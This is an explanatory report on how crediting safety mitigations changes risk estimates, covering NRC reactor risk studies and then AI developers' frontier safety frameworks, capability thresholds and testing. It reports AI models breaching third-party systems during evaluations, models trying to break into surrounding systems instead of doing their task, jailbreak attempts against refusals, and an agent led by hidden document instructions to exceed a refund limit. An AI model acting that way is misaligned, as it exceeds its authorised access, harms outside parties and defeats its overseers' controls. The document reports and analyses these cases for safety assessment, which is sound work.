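The NRC's Level 3 PRA project shows how large these effects can be at a real plant. In 2011 the agency's commissioners directed staff to estimate the risk posed by an entire site, from equipment failures to deaths among the public. The site has two Westinghouse pressurized-water reactors with large dry containments. The original model represents the plant as of 2012, and the staff later recalculated the results to include newer plant equipment.

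In *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project, Volume 3x*, Sancaktar, Wood and colleagues (2022) made three changes to the model of an operating reactor. They added new seals for the reactor's water circulation pumps, which can leak badly if their seals lose cooling. They added the portable generators and pumps that plants acquired after Fukushima. They also gave some credit to crews who might keep a steam-driven pump running without electricity if the portable equipment failed. In *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project, Volume 5*, Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025) added the portable equipment and the steam-driven pump to the model of a reactor that is shut down.

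In the table, "internal events" are accidents that begin with failures inside the plant. The middle column, from a volume the NRC released in 2023, also includes fires, earthquakes and high winds.

| Measure | Operating, internal events and floods | Operating, all hazards | Shut down, internal events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core damage | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ → 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ → 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ → 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
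| Large release, early or late | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ → 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ → 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ → 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Large early release | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ → 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ → 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ → 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Risk of early death for a person near the plant | 3.4 × 10⁻¹³ → 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹³ → 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² → 5.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Risk of fatal cancer for a person within 10 miles | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ → 9.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ → 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ → 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

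The first two columns are per year of operation and the last is per calendar year. In the last column, "early" releases are those with up to 20 hours' warning, instead of 3.5.

Sancaktar and colleagues also ran the operating reactor's model with the new seals alone, which gave a CDF of 5.7 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose a plant with the new seals lost both its portable equipment and the ability to run the steam-driven pump without power. An analyst who had given these two mitigations no credit would report 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ before and after the loss, while one who had credited them would report an increase of 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the largest the NRC will normally consider.

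The size of the increase depends on how reliable the lost equipment was. The analysts used their judgement to set the failure probability at 0.3 for the portable equipment and 0.3 for the steam-driven pump, so both fail in 9 percent of the relevant accidents. They also tried other values, and all their results fit a straight line, where *p* is the probability that both fail:

CDF = 2.37 × 10⁻⁵ + 3.31 × 10⁻⁵ × *p*

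If only the portable equipment is lost and the pump still fails 30 percent of the time, *p* rises from 0.09 to 0.3 and CDF rises by 7 × 10⁻⁶. Under the NRC's guidelines, a plant can normally make a change of that size only if its total CDF is below 10⁻⁴. For the reference plant, the total for all hazards is above 10⁻⁴ without credit for the newer equipment and just below it with credit. (The NRC cautions that the project's results will not be the sole basis for any decision about this particular plant.)

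By contrast, the agency's limit for cancer risk is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, about 30 times the original estimate and 50 times the updated one. The plant therefore meets that goal whether or not the analysis counts the newer equipment.

### What the equipment changed

The newer equipment made accidents less frequent but had little effect on their severity. Dividing the cancer risk by the CDF gives a nearby resident's average risk from one core damage accident. For internal events and floods at the operating reactor, that risk was about 4.0 in 10,000 before the changes and 3.6 in 10,000 after. It fell so little largely because the models credit the portable equipment for preventing core damage but not for reducing a release afterwards.

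The equipment changed the mix of accidents, which can make a conditional probability misleading. In the operating reactor's model, the probability that the containment fails or is bypassed, given a release of any size, rose from 0.66 to 0.79. It rose because the equipment prevented a larger share of the accidents in which the containment would have held than of those in which it would have failed or been bypassed, not because the containment was weaker. The frequency of accidents with a failed or bypassed containment fell by more than half, from about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

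LERF, the usual stand-in for the risk of early death, was misleading in another way. In the same model, it fell by 39 percent, while the risk of early death fell by only 6 percent. All of the reduction in LERF came from accidents in which hot gas bursts the steam generator tubes after core damage. Most of the risk of early death came from accidents in which reactor water escapes through a low-pressure system outside the containment, and portable generators do little to prevent those.

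During shutdown, the risk of early death fell by 64 percent. Nearly all of that risk came from accidents that start while the containment is open, and most of those begin with a loss of outside power, which the portable equipment is designed for. The effect of the portable generators on severe harm therefore depends heavily on when the accident happens.

The NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026) announced a draft summary volume in May 2026, which completed the project after 21 earlier draft reports. In *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report* (2026), written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, Anderson wrote that portable equipment had roughly halved CDF. That fits the results for internal events better than the total for all hazards, which fell by 38 percent even with the new seals included. Anderson also argued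 that the project gives no reason to require Level 3 studies of existing plants, because their margins to the safety goals are large. This argument is strong if the only question is whether a plant meets the goals, but it took the Level 3 calculation to show that the new equipment hardly reduced the risk of early death from the operating reactor.

### Maintenance priorities and rankings

Plant managers use PRAs to decide which equipment and procedures deserve the most attention. A common measure is *Fussell-Vesely importance*, the share of core damage frequency that comes from accidents involving a particular failure. That share depends on which mitigations the analysts credit.

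In the original model of the operating reactor, the two most important failures were common-cause failures of electrical equipment. In one, a pair of breakers fails to open after a loss of outside power. In the other, the devices that connect equipment to the emergency generators in the right order stop working. Together they contributed nearly a third of the CDF from internal events. Their contribution fell sharply once the analysts gave credit for portable equipment, which can usually make up for these failures.

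The most important failure then became the operators' failure to restart the plant's systems when power returns after a blackout. The restart takes a long series of steps, and the model assigns a 5.7 percent chance that operators will fail. This failure contributes more than a quarter of the updated CDF. The portable equipment gets no credit here because operators start using it only after they have declared an extended loss of power. A manager who might have spent money on breakers under the original ranking might instead simplify the restart procedure.

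The updated ranking also omits some credit for portable equipment. The loss of one of the plant's two main safety-related electrical supplies is among the largest remaining causes of core damage, and the two supplies together contribute 8.4 percent. Sancaktar and colleagues found that portable equipment could have prevented all the leading accidents of this kind, but they had not added the credit because it would have made little difference to the project's conclusions. That is reasonable for estimating the total, but someone who used the ranking to plan maintenance would give these supplies too much attention.

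An event's share of the CDF can also change when its underlying risk hasn't. During shutdown, the second-largest initiating event, after loss of outside power, is an error in which operators drain too much water from the reactor. Its share of the CDF rose from 10 to 19 percent after the update, although its frequency stayed almost the same. Fires' share of the operating reactor's CDF for all hazards rose from about 43 to 57 percent, even though the frequency of core damage from fires fell by 13 percent. The analysts assumed that portable equipment was less likely to work after a fire than after an ordinary power failure.

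Uncredited mitigations also matter when scheduling maintenance. In several stages of an outage, the reference plant has only one of its two sets of emergency power equipment available because the other is under repair. The portable generators are most valuable then, but a no-credit model gives managers no reason to avoid servicing them in the same week.

### The value of a new safeguard

Pessimistic baselines also affect cost-benefit tests, where they can make a useful improvement look worthless, as with the watertight doors in the flood example, or a poor purchase look worthwhile.

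Suppose a severe outcome at the invented plant would cost $10 billion, and the operator is considering two improvements. The first is a new safeguard that would halve the frequency of severe outcomes. The second is better heat protection for the existing equipment, which would cut its failure probability from 0.2 to 0.1. With credit for all the mitigations, either improvement would halve the frequency from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

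| Improvement | Yearly benefit with no credit for existing mitigations | Yearly benefit with full credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New safeguard | $500,000 | $15,000 |
| Better heat protection | $0 | $15,000 |

If the new safeguard and the heat protection each cost $100,000 a year, neither would be worth buying on these figures, but an analyst who used the no-credit estimate would recommend the safeguard. If each cost $10,000 a year, both would be worth buying. The analyst would reject the heat protection at either price.

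American nuclear regulation includes a test of this kind. Nourbakhsh explains in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* that the NRC does not consider cost when it decides what a plant needs for adequate protection of the public. To require more of existing plants, it generally has to show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. The agency's 2004 guidelines screened proposals by their effect on core damage frequency and by the chance that the containment fails early.

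Nourbakhsh objects that this screening can't handle a measure that only improves the containment and leaves CDF unchanged. The Level 3 project shows how large the missed benefit might be. Sancaktar and colleagues tested three hypothetical actions that operators could take long after core damage, each with a 10 percent chance of failure. Controlling the pressure in the containment cut the frequency of large releases to about a third of its original value. It had no effect on CDF, because the core was already damaged, or on LERF, because it came too late. Nourbakhsh suggests adding criteria that would account for such measures.

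### Smaller and later releases

The NRC's 2012 State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) looked more closely at how mitigation changes an accident. It modeled a few accidents, mostly total losses of electric power, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia. According to Nourbakhsh, the study selected accidents using a threshold similar to a release frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year, so it did not search for the worst possible case.

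The analysts simulated each accident with and without mitigation. In the mitigated version, crews successfully used portable pumps and other measures that plants had introduced after the attacks of September 2001, and all but one of the accidents ended without a release outside the plant. In the exception, an accident at Surry in which steam generator tubes burst, mitigation kept most of the radioactive material inside the containment and delayed the containment's failure by about two days. The analysts did not estimate how often crews would succeed, so their results show how mitigation can change the size and timing of a release but not how much it reduces the frequency of releases.

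Even without mitigation, the releases were much smaller and later than the worst one in a 1982 study that the NRC commissioned from Sandia National Laboratories to help it write rules on where to build reactors. That release contained about two-thirds of the core's caesium and nearly half its iodine, and it began an hour and a half after the accident started. SOARCA's unmitigated releases contained at most roughly 2 percent of the caesium. After a rapid loss of all power, they began at about 8 hours at Peach Bottom and 25 hours at Surry. The estimated risk of early death was close to zero.

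SOARCA also modeled unmitigated accidents, in which the extra measures were assumed to fail, so credit for those measures can't explain why the results for these accidents differ from the 1982 results. The difference came mostly from better models of how fuel melts, how long a containment holds and how much material settles inside it. Only adding credit for repairs to the 1982 figures would have left most of the pessimism in place. Assuming one severe release was reasonable for comparing sites, because the comparison depended mainly on population and weather, but it was much less suitable for estimating how much time people would have to evacuate.

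A mitigation can also reduce the harm without changing the frequency of any official category. One of the three late actions in the Level 3 project was preventing large gas explosions in the containment, for example by burning the gas in small amounts. With this action, the containment at the operating reactor failed later, from slowly rising pressure. Both outcomes count as large releases, so their combined frequency did not change, but the later failures released less material. Ending a release sooner had a larger effect. When the analysts assumed that crews or outside help would stop the release about two days after the accident began, instead of letting it run for up to seven, the margin to the cancer goal rose from a factor of 50 to about 150.

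Wood and colleagues found a less clear-cut case during shutdown. The plant's strategy for portable equipment includes opening a small vent in the containment, but the original model left this step out. When they assumed that crews would succeed 70 percent of the time, releases through small openings became about seven times as frequent. Some of these replaced larger failures of the containment, which was probably an improvement. Others came from containments that would otherwise have stayed intact, so the frequency of large releases rose. LERF did not change, so someone who looked only at LERF would have concluded that venting made no difference.

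### Planning for an evacuation

Emergency planners need to know how much warning people will have. For representative accidents at the operating reactor, Sancaktar and colleagues calculated the time from the declaration of a general emergency until 1 percent of the core's iodine had escaped. The frequencies below include the newer equipment.

| How the material escapes | Frequency per year of operation | Warning time |
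| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat bursts steam generator tubes | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 hours |
| Burning gas breaks the containment | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 hours |
| Pressure slowly breaks the containment | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 143 hours |

Planners who assumed that the containment always fails immediately would prepare only for something like the first case. They have good reason to include it, since emergency plans exist for accidents in which other safeguards have failed. But the slower releases are together about 60 times as frequent and call for different decisions. With three hours' warning, some people may be safer staying indoors than getting caught in traffic. With 30 hours, a hospital has time to arrange ambulances and places for its patients, instead of moving frail people in a rush.

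A plan designed only for fast releases would also neglect the period after the release. In the shutdown study, most of the estimated cancer risk comes from small doses that people receive over many years after returning to decontaminated areas. Evacuating faster would do little to reduce those doses. Stopping the release earlier would leave less contamination, and the authorities could also wait longer before letting people return.

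## AI assessments that assume failure or ignore safeguards

When a machine-learning program controls a valve in a factory, analysts can give it no credit, assuming that it will fail and checking whether the equipment around it would still prevent an accident. When a company assesses a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, it usually begins by giving no credit to the model's safeguards instead. It assumes that the model works well and asks what people could do with it if nothing restricted its use.

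### Digital controls that fail together

Suppose a reactor has four identical digital channels, any one of which can shut it down, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in a trillion demands (10⁻¹²). But if the channels run the same software, and 1 percent of each channel's failures come from errors in it, all four fail together about once in 100,000 demands (10⁻⁵), ten million times as often.

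It is hard to show that the right share is 1 percent rather than 10 percent, because a programming error can stay hidden until an unusual input triggers it. In 1993 the NRC adopted a policy on digital controls that doesn't require an estimate of this share. Applicants have to work through each event in the plant's safety analysis assuming that a common-cause failure disables the digital system. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs another way to perform that function, one that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. It also needs displays and manual controls in the main control room that don't depend on the digital system.

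The policy requires pessimism only about the software. Once applicants have assumed that the software fails, they can use best-estimate methods to calculate how the plant behaves. If operators have 40 minutes to start a pump by hand, according to a realistic calculation, and need 10 in drills, the applicant has a good case for relying on the operators. In 2023 the Commission expanded the policy to allow risk-informed arguments, so an applicant can now try to show that a particular failure adds too little risk to justify an automatic backup.

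An argument of that kind needs failure probabilities. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes tools that Idaho National Laboratory is developing to estimate these probabilities. The tools cover failures that spread between systems, which may share an input, a functional requirement or a design even if they serve different purposes. The laboratory has also begun to analyse the reliability of control systems that include machine learning. In one case study, a machine-learning program had to predict the temperature at the centre of the fuel in an experimental reactor while one of its temperature readings slowly drifted. Shorthill and colleagues caution that their analyses demonstrate the methods and don't fully reflect any specific control system.

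### Confining a machine-learning controller

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, takes a similar approach to AI in nuclear plants. One example comes from the chemical industry, where engineers trained a program to control the level of a tank because a conventional controller wasn't adequate. Once trained, it worked perfectly. Before using such a program in a nuclear plant, Bye would want to *confine* it by limiting its inputs and outputs so that engineers can test it for its intended job. Confinement and testing would deal with what can go wrong and how likely it is, and backup safety systems with the consequences if the controller failed anyway.

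In a hypothetical version of the tank, the controller can open one inlet valve, the pipe delivers at most 5 litres a second, and the tank has room for another 3,000 litres. Even in the worst case, with the valve held fully open, the tank takes at least 10 minutes to overflow. A separate float switch that closes a second valve within 5 seconds therefore has plenty of time. We can conclude this without understanding the controller's program, because the pipe's width limits the flow.

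Analysts who assume that the controller will fail can avoid estimating the severity of its mistakes, but they still have to estimate their frequency or find a limit on it. That frequency affects how often the tank overflows. If the float switch fails once in 1,000 demands and the controller needs it once a year, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If the controller needs it every week, the tank overflows about once in 19 years.

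The argument also fails if the program affects the backup. Bye asks how engineers would know that a system is confined, and whether AI might introduce common-cause failures that nobody has thought of. An AI system that helps to plan repairs has no direct control over the plant, but its mistakes could leave hidden faults in safety equipment. A language model that sorts old incident reports for engineers raises few concerns, since they have time to check its work. But if the plant later uses the same model to advise operators during an emergency, its errors could affect the reactor within minutes.

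Bye contrasts language models that answer correctly 94 percent of the time with nuclear failure rates of around 10⁻⁶. If both rates are per use, the models fail about 60,000 times as often. A plant could still use such a model if its safety case relied on other equipment. Bye thinks the field isn't ready for AI in emergency shutdown, since the industry has been sceptical even of ordinary digital systems there.

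Many proposals rely on a person as the backup. Bye concludes that AI should not act on safety systems or in the control loop without human oversight, but doubts that operators will always be able to intervene after long periods of only watching, during which their skills may fade. An AI adviser that gives wrong answers can do more harm than one that stops working, because operators go back to their own instruments if the screen is blank but may not if they get a confident wrong diagnosis. Analysts who assume that the AI "fails" therefore need to consider misleading output as well as no output.

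A general-purpose model, unlike equipment in a plant, has no fixed setting. The same model may write software for one customer and answer chemistry questions for another, and it has no physical dimension, like the width of a pipe, that its developer could measure to find the worst it could do. Developers have mostly responded by measuring what their models can do.

### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards. It is a rough measure of inherent risk, since it concerns what the model could do without safeguards. The developer then judges the residual risk, taking into account refusals, monitoring and other protections. The Department of Energy similarly uses its unmitigated dose to determine which safeguards a facility needs. Unlike a dose in rem, though, a capability threshold usually doesn't measure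 harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal. OpenAI writes one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, and judges the remaining risk from the two together (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

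The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, defines thresholds called critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures to reduce it. Before releasing a model that has reached one, the company reviews a *safety case*, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk manageable.

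The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. A model reaches the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace and automation is a likely reason. Every three to six months, the company must publish a report on the risk that remains after its safeguards and how effective it thinks those safeguards are.

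A developer whose model is well below a threshold doesn't need to take credit for safeguards in that area. OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, fixed 78 percent of 41 real bugs from the company's own research, and OpenAI judged this result to be below its level of concern for AI that improves itself. Anthropic likewise expects that the argument for ruling out sabotage may at first rely heavily on what its models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will have to rest on monitoring, restricted access, and evidence that the models don't tend to deceive people. As models become more capable, developers therefore come to depend on the safeguards that a no-credit analysis leaves out.

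Anthropic has also changed its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry-wide recommendations still include making a strong argument that risk is low, but the company no longer commits to following them whatever its competitors do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could end up less safe.

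### Testing models without their refusals

Most public models refuse at least some dangerous requests. A developer that tested only the public version could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. A user who found a way around the refusals would have a more dangerous tool than the developer expected. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals, or give testers wider access than the public has.

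On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, although OpenAI had not yet classified the model, it paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. This was part of a precautionary approach that the company had also taken to biology in 2025, according to the article.

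By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, the company built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. Some of these results came from a version with wider access for security work, not the default one. Experts also watched Astra break out of a well-protected browser and take control of a well-protected operating system.

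An outside laboratory, Irregular, got less clear-cut results. The first two rows of the table come from Irregular's tests and the last two from OpenAI's.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenges solved on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Forbidden requests refused when testers tried to get around the refusals | 59% | 91.5% |
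| Tests in which the model tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |

OpenAI reported that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and that neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. From these results alone, someone might have placed Astra below the Critical level. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' findings, which was the more cautious choice.

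The tests in the first two rows measure capability, the third measures a safeguard, and the fourth measures the model's own tendencies. OpenAI ran the fourth test without its usual cyber safeguards because monitors that stopped the model would have hidden what it was trying to do. A developer can therefore assess risk without relying on monitoring while still counting the protection that the model's training provides.

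Analysts of reactors and plutonium stores remove the filter only in a calculation, but AI developers actually remove the safeguards, which can be dangerous. During a cybersecurity test earlier in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a third-party company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it then used for public models would have prevented the breach, which suggests that they weren't in place during the test. Anthropic later said that it had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal.

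OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the breach while it isolated its systems and expanded monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes keeping models in closed environments during research, then adding alignment tests, close monitoring and protection against misuse as more people get access. A test without refusals still needs some safeguards, and the developer has to credit those in its risk assessment before the test begins.

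### Giving credit back before release

OpenAI could not have released Astra based on the capability assessment alone. It released the model because it judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. That judgment had to cover both attacks by people using Astra and attacks Astra might carry out without being asked.

The refusal rate of 91.5 percent would be weak protection by itself. If each attempt to get around the refusals had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, a person who tried eight times would succeed at least once about half the time. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that check conversations, stricter limits for accounts that look risky, and investigators who look for abuse afterwards. For biology, OpenAI trained the refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same request. Engineers give reactors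 backups of a different design for the same reason.

The company's internal safeguards report informed a recommendation by its safety advisers and then a decision by its leaders. The public summary describes the threats in some detail, including an attack on the financial system that costs billions of dollars, but gives no overall probability that the safeguards would fail. Outsiders can see which safeguards the company credited with reducing the risk, but not how much credit it gave them.

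OpenAI describes its general approach in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It published this document in May to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union, but the older framework remains the basis for its own practices. The company does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the residual risk is too high. If the risk is acceptable, it records why and which foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning.

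### Safety margins

OpenAI treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may later find better tools or ways of instructing it. Testing a model with its refusals removed gives a more pessimistic result, but testers can still miss abilities they didn't know how to bring out. Developers can respond by treating a model as having crossed a threshold whenever they can't rule that out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

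The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. (Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.) The margin must account for uncertainty about the danger, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's examples include a model that becomes more capable after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. Companies can therefore count safeguards as reducing risk, but must allow for the possibility that the safeguards will work less well than expected.

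Suppose a developer thinks a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60 on some test, and better tools have raised the scores of earlier models by up to 15 points after release. The developer could allow for this by applying stronger safeguards to any model that scores 45 or more. A model that scores 50 today would then get them, even though it might never reach 60.

The Code does not set the size of the margin. Choosing a figure for AI, like the tenfold margin in the NRC's simplified release method, requires some idea of how far wrong the assessments tend to be. Developers can start to collect this evidence by recording how much each model's scores rise after its first assessment.

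### Severity and probability

The Code requires companies to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but allows qualitative estimates. OpenAI says it estimates both for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It calls a risk severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. These are minimums, so the category has no upper limit, like the NRC's "large" release. OpenAI's published tiers describe what a model can do, not how often it would cause harm or to how many people.

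In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. No developer published severity or probability scores for the risks it identified. All 12 scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios for how a model could lead to a disaster.

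Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A developer that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent overall, but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas. A company may be able to improve its governance just by copying what others already do, but better risk analysis probably requires methods that nobody has yet developed for AI.

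Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks, so a company could have better estimates in its internal files or in the documents it publishes with each model. They also assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, before the company began to require reports on remaining risk. Still, a framework without numbers makes it hard for outsiders to notice if a company accepts more risk. An official can see that a plant's standard has become ten times weaker when its limit moves from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, but a company can change what it counts as "acceptable" without changing the word.

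### A worst-case test of open-weight models

When a developer releases a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and train it further. The developer can't monitor its use, ban users or take the model back. Other people can also remove the model's refusals, so it is fairly realistic for an assessment to give those refusals no credit.

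Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a skilled and well-funded group would train the model to be as useful as possible for causing harm. They did this training themselves for biology and cybersecurity, then ran the resulting versions through the tests OpenAI used for its most advanced models.

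The altered versions performed worse than o3, a model that OpenAI offered only through its own service and had judged to be below the High level in both areas. Compared with open-weight models that other developers had already released, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the state of the art. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

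This test was stronger than switching off the refusals, because the researchers also tried to add dangerous skills. But it is a worst case only for the methods they tried and the tasks they chose. Under OpenAI's rule for one-time tests, the results are a lower bound on what a determined group could achieve. The comparison with o3 concerns inherent risk, while the comparison with other open-weight models concerns how much the release would add to the existing danger.

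### Added risk and existing defences

The most common criticism of tests without safeguards is that they ignore the tools and defences that already exist. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that a study of misuse should measure *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and other software. They argued that it should also consider society's existing defences, such as the spam filter that an AI-written fraud email still has to get past. They reviewed research on open models and found that many studies had left out such defences or had not compared the model with older tools, so those studies could not show that the models added risk.

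Leaving out defences can distort an estimate of added risk in more than one way. Suppose attackers launch 20 serious cyberattacks a year without an AI model and 30 with it.

| Existing defences | Successful attacks without the model | Successful attacks with the model | Added by the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No credit | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Stop 95% of attacks | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Stop 95% without the model but 90% with it | 1 | 3 | 2 |

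A study that reported only the 30 would not show that the model made any difference. If defences are given no credit, the model appears to add 10 successful attacks a year, when the true figure is 0.5 or 2. In the last row, however, the model triples the number of successful attacks, while the no-credit calculation shows only a 50% increase. Existing defences deserve credit only to the extent that they would also work against attackers who have the model.

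Developers can reply that they use threshold tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so counting the safeguards first would be circular. This is a good defence of the tests, but it doesn't justify presenting the results as an estimate of how much harm the model will do. It also doesn't explain why a test should leave out defences that the developer doesn't control, such as spam filters.

Marginal risk also depends on the starting point. If each of ten releases adds 10 percent to the risk left by the one before, every developer can truthfully say its model adds little, but the total risk grows to 2.6 times its original level. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry because several developers measure risk relative to their competitors.

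Some thresholds avoid this problem by fixing the date of the baseline. For its middle tier of chemical and biological risk, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. In its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date still lets analysts separate the effect of AI from that of libraries and search engines, but it prevents developers from using each new model to justify the next. Over time the comparison becomes less useful for judging a single release, because people already have access to newer models than the baseline includes.

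If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it has to describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It also has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. When the marginal argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company have to approve the risk report, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

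## AI risk estimates that credit defences, response and recovery

When a company decides that its safeguards make a powerful AI model acceptable to release, it credits those safeguards with reducing risk, usually without publishing a figure. Some researchers have tried to quantify what could keep an AI failure from causing lasting harm. Their estimates differ widely, partly because some count only the controls around the model, while others also count victims' defences or humanity's ability to survive a disaster.

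### From failure to harm

The expected loss from an AI failure depends on three factors, which Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, multiplies together:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure) × average severity of the harm

The middle factor is the chance that a failure still does harm after the controls have acted. The table gives Srivastava's invented figures for three versions of an AI agent, with the loss per session in arbitrary units of money.

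| Version of the agent | P(failure) | P(harm given failure) | Average severity | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No independent check | 0.04 | 0.80 | 60 | 1.92 |
| Separate server enforces a limit | 0.04 | 0.01 | 70 | 0.028 |
| Same limit, and the agent has less authority | 0.03 | 0.005 | 60 | 0.009 |

The limit cuts the expected loss by a factor of almost 70, although the agent fails just as often. The average severity rises from 60 to 70 because the failures that still get through are the larger ones. An assessor who withdraws credit for the limit therefore has to restore both the 0.80 and the average severity of 60. Restoring only the 0.80 would give an expected loss of 2.24, which is higher than the loss with no limit.

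This formula covers only harm that starts with a failure. An AI system can also do harm while working as intended, or because someone misuses it. For misuse, Srivastava multiplies the chance of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds despite the controls and by the severity of the harm. People may try more or less often once they learn how good the controls are, so a test result holds only for the level of effort and version tested.

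### How much credit a test supports

Srivastava would credit a control only for its measured performance, and would use the cautious end of the statistical range instead of the observed rate. If a control never fails in 29 independent tests, an assessor can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 10 percent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 1 percent of the time takes 299 tests without a failure, and showing less than 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

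In a second invented example, an agent can refund customers. In 3 of 20 tests, instructions hidden in a document led it to request a refund above its limit. The testers then forced 25 such requests, and the payment system completed none of them. With a slightly stricter confidence interval, the payment system's failure rate could still be as high as 13.7 percent, above the 10 percent maximum set for a small trial. After engineers added an independent check, none of 60 forced requests went through, lowering the upper bound to 6 percent. That is low enough for the trial, but it would be weak protection if thousands of people were trying to trick the agent.

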